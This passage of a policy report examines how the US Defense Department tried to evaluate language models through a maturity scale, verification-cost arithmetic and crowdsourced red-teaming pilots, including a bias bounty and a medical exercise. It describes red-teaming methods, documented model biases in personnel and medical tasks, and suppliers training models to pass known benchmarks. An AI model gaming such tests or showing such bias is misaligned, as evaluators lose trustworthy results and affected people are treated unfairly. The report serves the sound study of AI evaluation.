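The comparison works as a warning against taking one's hands off the wheel, but it is weaker as a method of measurement. A driver can leave lane-keeping to the car and still choose the exit, because those are separate jobs. Someone who asks for a summary has to check the same work the model has just done. Drivers can also usually see when a car is leaving its lane, but a false sentence in a report looks like a true one. Martell himself said that validating the output took "a very high cognitive load".

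The level also depends on the task. One model might be excellent at rearranging a table and poor at finding an obscure regulation, so "a level-three model" means little unless the task is named. The slides accounted for this by tying levels of automation to individual uses. According to the slides, deploying munitions requires much more confidence than military planning. But this makes the scale much more complicated, because with 200 uses and 10 models, the department could need 2,000 ratings, and more whenever a supplier changed a model.

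Another problem is that the top of the scale, the equivalent of a car that needs no driver, may be unreachable. Streilein told his audience that "the LLM is not an oracle, its answers always have to be verified." If that is always true, users would have to keep checking for errors even at the higher levels, though those levels could still indicate how often to expect them.

### The difficulty of measuring a good answer

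The CDAO had asked industry for ways to build the scale and received more than 35 proposals. At the February session, John Snow Labs presented a way to convert benchmark scores into levels, and Tenet3 proposed a scorecard. Parsons Corporation's *LLM Maturity Model Presentation* separated qualities that any task might need from those that depend on how the model is used. It set aside qualities that a task cannot determine, such as training costs.

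All of these schemes need a reliable way to score answers. One experiment in the session's slides used SelfCheckGPT, a method that puts the same question to a model repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of invention, although a model can also be consistently wrong. The researchers compared two versions of its score with the judgment of subject-matter experts. One version was only minimally related to the experts' ratings of accuracy, and the other was unrelated. According to the slides, other work had found the method promising, so this result doesn't refute it in general, but it does show why a department can't buy an automatic scoring method and assume that it measures truth.

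Experts remain the best judges, but checking answers takes up their time. Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute used the session to work out when that time cancels the benefit of using a model. He assumed that a person checks every answer and asks for another until one is acceptable. If a fraction *p* of answers is acceptable, the person needs 1/*p* attempts on average. With *G* as the time to generate an answer and *V* as the time to check it, the expected total time is (*G* + *V*)/*p*. The model saves time only if this is less than *H*, the time the person would need to do the task alone. The break-even value of *p* is therefore (*G* + *V*)/*H*.

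His times for three tasks give very different results:

| Task | Done by hand | Generated by model | Checked by person | Acceptable answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 11% |
| Summary of 10 pages | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Extracting names and other details from a case note | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Cannot break even |

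A user can check a script quickly by running it. Checking details extracted from a case note takes as long as extracting them, so even a perfect model would save no time if the user checked everything. Better models produce a higher share of acceptable answers, but that alone doesn't make the answers quicker to check.

The times came from a very small group of fairly skilled people. Blair Johnson expected less skilled people to save more time, because doing the task alone would take them much longer. But his calculation depends on users recognizing bad answers, which novices are the least likely to do. Martell told Congress he thought the technology became dangerous when novices replaced experts. Matt Gaetz, a Republican member of the committee, replied that he saw many novices perform like experts once they had a language model. Both can be right about different work, since a novice can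 check whether a script runs but may not know whether a legal summary has left out the decisive case.

### Two tasks on the scale

Two invented tasks make the CDAO's approach easier to judge. In the first, a clerk wants to summarize a 10-page report on building repairs. The summary must be faithful to the report, but it requires no outside knowledge and would still be useful if it missed a small detail. The clerk's unit tests the model on old reports that already have summaries the staff trust. If 90 percent of the model's summaries are acceptable, the work takes about 34 minutes on average with checks and second attempts included, down from 45, based on Blair Johnson's times. A model in the middle of the scale would probably be good enough if the clerk knows the buildings and reads the summary before sending it. Streilein had similar work in mind when he said the most promising uses were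 in the back office.

In the second task, an officer planning a strike has a folder of reports and wants a list of every hospital, school and shelter near the target. The model has to extract places from the text, match different names for the same building and detect outdated reports. Success depends almost entirely on completeness, because missing a site may get people killed, while a false entry wastes a few minutes of the officer's time.

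The choice of metric also matters. The session's slides include F1, a common score that combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model finds). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model that misses a protected site can get a higher F1 score than one that finds them all. Suppose the folder mentions 20 protected sites. Model A lists all of them except a hospital, adds nothing else, and scores 97 percent. Model B lists all 20, plus two buildings that don't belong there, and scores 95 percent.

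The officer must read every report to be sure that nothing is missing, so the model saves no time. A better workflow is for the officer to make the list first and the model to look for anything the officer overlooked. A fairly weak model could still be useful in that role, as long as the officer doesn't read less carefully, expecting it to catch mistakes. Streilein's insistence on a workflow process rather than a pass mark makes good sense here.

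He saw intelligence analysts as another promising group of users. They already work with unreliable information and routinely double-check it, and they would treat the model's output the same way.

### What became of version 1.0

The schedule had already slipped when Streilein spoke in March 2024. A Task Force Lima presentation in late 2023, published by the CDAO, gave December 31 as the deadline for an initial evaluation framework. Streilein promised version 1.0 for the end of June and said the office expected to keep revising it. Lugo, the task force's head, told Inside Defense that an initial version would go out "for comment and evaluation within the next month". The CDAO does not appear to have published the framework, though a draft may have circulated inside the department.

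Streilein left that summer, and in December the CDAO replaced Task Force Lima with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had a more practical job. According to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, Plumb said that the task force's recommendations were concrete enough to move to "actual execution", with early purchases and places to experiment. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* gives priority to pilots in the areas that the task force identified, so the list of uses carried over, though the scale for judging models did not.

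Other projects took up parts of the maturity model, but no single product replaced it. The most direct attempt at the datasets was a one-year contract that the CDAO gave Scale AI, a San Francisco company, in early 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing*, department insiders would help write questions and good answers, and layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one a person in the military would give. The company would reserve these "holdout" sets for testing. The results would go into model cards, short documents on where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Officials also wanted a warning when a model in use strayed from the subjects they had tested it on. Scale AI was not a fully independent tester, because it had partnerships with OpenAI and Meta, which make language models.

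The department was still looking for a common testing system two years later. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for one through a project called MYSTIC DEPOT, which the CDAO did not run. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), officials wanted software that could test any supplier's AI in the same way, on open and classified networks, with benchmarks written for government work. The software also had to run hostile prompts automatically, simulate failing communications and monitor models continuously.

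The request goes further than Streilein's plan in two useful ways. Officials asked for benchmarks with "gaming resistance", since a supplier that knows the test can train a model to pass it. They also wanted to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which would show whether a human check catches errors. The request shows what officials thought they lacked, but it doesn't establish that a working test exists. Companies had until March 24 to respond.

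The department began using the models without waiting for it, launching GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025. By April 2026 the portal had more than 1.2 million users, who had built 100,000 agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* attributes the figures to Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, who said users had built the agents in about two weeks. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to add ChatGPT in July.

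Glassman said he cared more about gains in efficiency than about the number of users, but he didn't expect "cold, hard metrics" for every gain. As evidence, he cited a report to Congress that a short-staffed team wrote with GenAI.mil and called its best in five years. That may be true, but the team was judging its own work, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much the model contributed or how many errors it introduced.

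Agents also make Streilein's rule about verification harder to follow. A clerk can read one summary before sending it, but an agent may take a dozen steps before anyone sees a result, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. The slides for the February 2024 session already included a partial remedy for high-consequence uses, requiring the system to ask for approval before certain actions. Someone still has to decide which actions need approval, and whoever is asked needs enough time and knowledge to refuse.

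## What did the bias bounty and red-teaming pilots test and find?

While the CDAO was still working on its scale for language models, it also looked for their failures more directly. Its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) program invited large groups of people to look for bad answers. Members of the public probed one chatbot in early 2024, and military clinicians and analysts later examined three models for medical use. Both groups reported problems, including bias against some kinds of people, but the CDAO published too little about the results for outsiders to tell how often the models failed.

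### The first bias bounty

The first contest ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024. The department already paid outsiders to find security holes through programs such as Hack the Pentagon, and DefenseScoop had reported in 2023 that the department wanted to apply the same approach to AI. ConductorAI, a software firm, and Bugcrowd, a platform for outside security testing, ran the contest for the CDAO. Participants tested an open-source chatbot, reportedly Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to the announcement carried by HSToday, the public could take part without coding experience.

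The winner, a GitHub employee who signs himself Keith, wrote the fullest account, *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. It describes two rounds. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for the second round, where they competed for money. If all 35 places were filled, the organizers accepted at least 175 findings in the first round. Nextgov reported a prize fund of $24,000, and Keith wrote that most of it went to the top three.

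Contestants typed in an invented but plausible military task, read the chatbot's answer and pressed a button to report any bias. Bugcrowd's staff checked whether they could reproduce the problem, and ConductorAI scored it against a rubric.

### What counted as bias

The contest rules used "the legal notion of bias", which Nextgov quoted as a disproportionate impact on a federally protected class, such as race, sex, age, religion, disability or pregnancy. This was much narrower than the "systematic errors" in the CDAO's 2023 call for a contractor. A chatbot that gave equally bad advice to everyone would not have counted as biased. The contest therefore tested only part of the department's "equitable" principle.

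Within those limits, Keith found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. When he asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly favored those whose chief executives were men with traditional English names. He found similar patterns when he asked it to pick candidates for officer training or decide which whistleblower complaints deserved priority. For one medical research project, it leaned toward young men, although his prompt had told it to choose a diverse group.

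Keith supported some of his reports with a repetition test. He could make the model choose the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and he calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.06 percent of the time. The actual chance is far lower. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so if each choice were random, the chance that nine further runs would all match the first would be one in a billion.

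But repetition rules out only chance, since a chatbot might keep choosing the same three people because they come first on the list or have the best records. A better test is to swap the names on two records and change nothing else. If the chatbot still picks the same name, now on the other record, the name is affecting the decision. Keith wrote that he eventually worked in roughly this way, holding most factors constant and varying one or a few.

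The judges had trouble deciding what to accept. They rejected some answers because the model hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", including one that described women as likely to be caretakers at home. It is reasonable to distinguish a hedged stereotype from a recommendation to pass over a woman for a job, but Keith complained that the judges often didn't explain their rejections. When he asked Bugcrowd to correct the priority of about a dozen findings, it reclassified them as "Not Applicable". The number of valid findings therefore depended on the judges as well as the chatbot.

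Keith submitted 150 findings in all. He was grateful to the organizers, who he said had started with no taxonomy for scoring and no clear guidelines on what counted as biased. Bugcrowd said the work included documenting how to classify bias flaws and rank their severity. Those rules may have been the contest's most useful product. Bugcrowd also quoted ConductorAI's founder, Zach Long, calling the partnership "highly successful", but both companies had a commercial interest in saying so.

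The CDAO does not appear to have published the number of valid findings, the failure rate or the winning submissions. Keith's examples are good evidence that this model could favor some groups in personnel decisions, but weak evidence of how often it did so and even weaker evidence about today's models.

### The missing second bounty

The CDAO had promised two bounties. Perez (2024), a reporter for MeriTalk, listed BiasBounty.AI as another partner, evidently for the second, which was to "soon follow" the first.

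The second bounty probably never took place. The CDAO's list of announcements up to mid-July 2024 includes the launch of the first bounty but not a second. When the office described its earlier work in January 2025, it mentioned only one exercise with a cash bounty and dated it to spring 2024. The first bounty was scheduled to end slightly earlier, in February, so the office could have meant an unannounced second one, but it was more likely dating the first loosely. The CDAO does not appear to have explained what happened to the plan for a second.

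### The medical pilot

On January 2, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced that it had completed another CAIRT pilot, this one on military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health-care software. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health-care analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They compared three popular language models in two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot.

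A summary can leave out something the doctor wrote, and an advice chatbot can also make up information. Either error could harm a patient. The department was considering these uses, so testers in the pilot could find problems before a hospital relied on the tools.

According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), the organizers invited people in the military health system who had expressed interest, and kept their identities private. Participants used fictional cases instead of patient records, with instructions to simulate realistic situations. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias during the evaluation, and a department spokesperson declined to name them afterward.

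The participants produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some findings involved demographic bias but shared little else, so the public doesn't know which groups the models were biased against or whether the bias would have changed anyone's treatment.

### What 800 findings can show

Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) led with the number of findings. That number shows that clinicians and analysts could find many apparent problems in these models, but not how dangerous the models were. A hospital considering buying one would still have good reason to test for such problems.

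To judge that, a reader would first need to know how many prompts the participants tried. If 200 participants had tried 10 prompts each, and no prompt had produced more than one finding, 800 findings would mean that 40 percent of prompts exposed a possible problem. With 100 prompts each, the figure would be 4 percent. Several people may also have reported the same fault. Because participants volunteered, a few very persistent ones could have supplied much of the total. Keith, for example, made 150 submissions to the earlier bounty.

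Severity matters just as much, since a summary that omits a patient's drug allergy and one that gets the patient's job wrong could each count as one finding. The CDAO called the findings "potential" and did not report how many its reviewers had confirmed or how serious they were.

It would also help to compare the models with people doing the same work, since doctors leave things out of notes too. If doctors omitted an important allergy from three summaries in 100 and a model omitted it from one, the model would be safer in that respect. The pilot compared three models with one another, but the CDAO did not publish separate results for them, so a buyer could not use the total even to choose among the three.

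*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports a similar exercise outside the military in fuller detail. In that exercise, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested versions of ChatGPT with realistic clinical cases. They wrote 376 distinct prompts, and six medically trained reviewers checked the answers. Of 1,504 responses, 20.1 percent were inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. The rate was 25.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 16 percent for GPT-4.

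Readers can use those figures to compare models, but they are not error rates for ordinary medical practice, because the participants were trying to provoke failures. Participants in the medical pilot were told to simulate realistic situations, which might have brought its failure rate closer to that of normal use, but the CDAO did not publish that rate.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them to name different harms in more or less detail. This gave them 45 versions. They then had the same AI attacker, using the same method, produce 100 prompts from each version, and tried every prompt on five models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

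Instructions that described the harm in very general or very specific terms produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also tended to produce more successes, while those with explicit definitions of harm produced fewer. Feffer and colleagues concluded that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. That is fair for a total such as 800, but a little strong for a finding such as Keith's, which is still an example whatever his instructions were. The attacker in their study was an AI model, so instructions may affect human volunteers more or less strongly.

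Just before the bounty's second round, according to Keith, ConductorAI changed some rules to steer contestants toward the findings it wanted. An increase in findings of a certain kind in that round would therefore not have meant that the chatbot had become more biased. The CDAO does not appear to have published the full instructions for the medical pilot.

### Why use a crowd?

The CDAO argued that crowds produce a lot of data and bring in many kinds of people, including some who may later benefit from the system. That makes sense for medicine, because a nurse may notice that a fluent summary of a clinical note leaves out a detail the next shift needs, while an AI engineer may miss it.

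In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argued that developers' own red teams cover too little ground because they may know too much about the system they are testing, rely on the company's own categories of harm and include too few kinds of people. Standard lists of AI risks can also be too general to guide testers in a particular setting. Members of Humane Intelligence co-wrote the paper, which recommends the sort of exercise their organization runs.

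Three exercises in 2024 were separate from the medical pilot. In the first, run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 457 US residents enrolled to attack three language models. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. For the second, the organizers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person at a security conference in October. The third, with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

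Kennedy and colleagues reported that the Singapore exercise provided useful data for new benchmarks. But their short paper doesn't compare the crowd with a professional team given the same time and money, so it can't show that the crowd found more. The case for including people with relevant knowledge is stronger than the case for including large numbers of people.

The CDAO's medical participants knew the work they were simulating, whereas contestants in its bounty had to imagine military tasks. The bounty's winner was a software security researcher. Calling both exercises "crowdsourced" hides this difference. Even a well-informed crowd needs skilled reviewers to reproduce and judge every report, and volunteers without clearances cannot test a system with classified data.

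### From findings to assurance

Streilein had listed "Adversarial / Red Teaming" in his slides among the areas of interest for test and evaluation. The pilots could supply some of the evidence in his formula for justified confidence. If a developer claims that a medical chatbot gives equally good advice to men and women, one clear counterexample can disprove the claim. Finding none supports the claim only if people looked hard enough in the right places.

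The CDAO used the same language when it said that continued CAIRT testing would contribute to "justified confidence across DoD use cases". That would require the department to turn the findings into tests it could repeat after a developer changed the model. The CDAO promised to do this with benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers and tools.

The ChatGPT exercise shows why such datasets would be useful. Its organizers tried their prompts on GPT-4o, which came out after the event, and found 20.4 percent of the responses inappropriate. Of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5, 21.5 percent became inappropriate in updated models, so a hospital that assumed updates could only improve its chatbot would miss those failures.

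The military datasets do not appear to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* stated that the department still lacked standardized AI safety benchmarks and recommended a central repository for them under the CDAO. The office may have kept the medical datasets internal to stop suppliers from training on them, but it could still have disclosed how many test cases it made and whether any purchase had depended on them.

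The effect on policy is also hard to trace. According to CDAO's *Matthew Johnson Biography* (2025), Johnson's division wrote the department's guidance on generative AI using insights from his team's research projects. The pilots may well have been among them, but the biography doesn't name the projects. The department spokesperson told DefenseScoop in January 2025 that the CDAO was also producing a playbook so other parts of the department could run their own exercises. The 2023 call for a contractor had already set that as a goal for the bounties.

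Martell and Johnson spoke publicly about the first bounty, and Martell said its outcome could "powerfully impact" future AI policies and adoption. Johnson led the medical pilot and called it "an essential pathfinder" for future research and assurance. Streilein had left the Pentagon months before the CDAO announced the medical results, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on them or on the bounty.

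Johnson gave crowdsourcing a larger role in his 2025 keynote slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*. The difficulties he listed were the rapid pace of the technology, a shortage of assurance staff, and immature methods for testing and aligning AI. His approaches were to crowdsource, automate and draw on several disciplines. A crowd can supply more people and unfamiliar expertise, but the slides include no pilot results showing how much crowdsourcing helped.

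The same slides list red-teaming of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, as a capability under development. According to a later biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, Johnson's division now leads this work for the department. Automation could let a small staff run far more attacks, but Feffer and colleagues point out that people still write the instructions and so help decide which harms the attacks can reveal.
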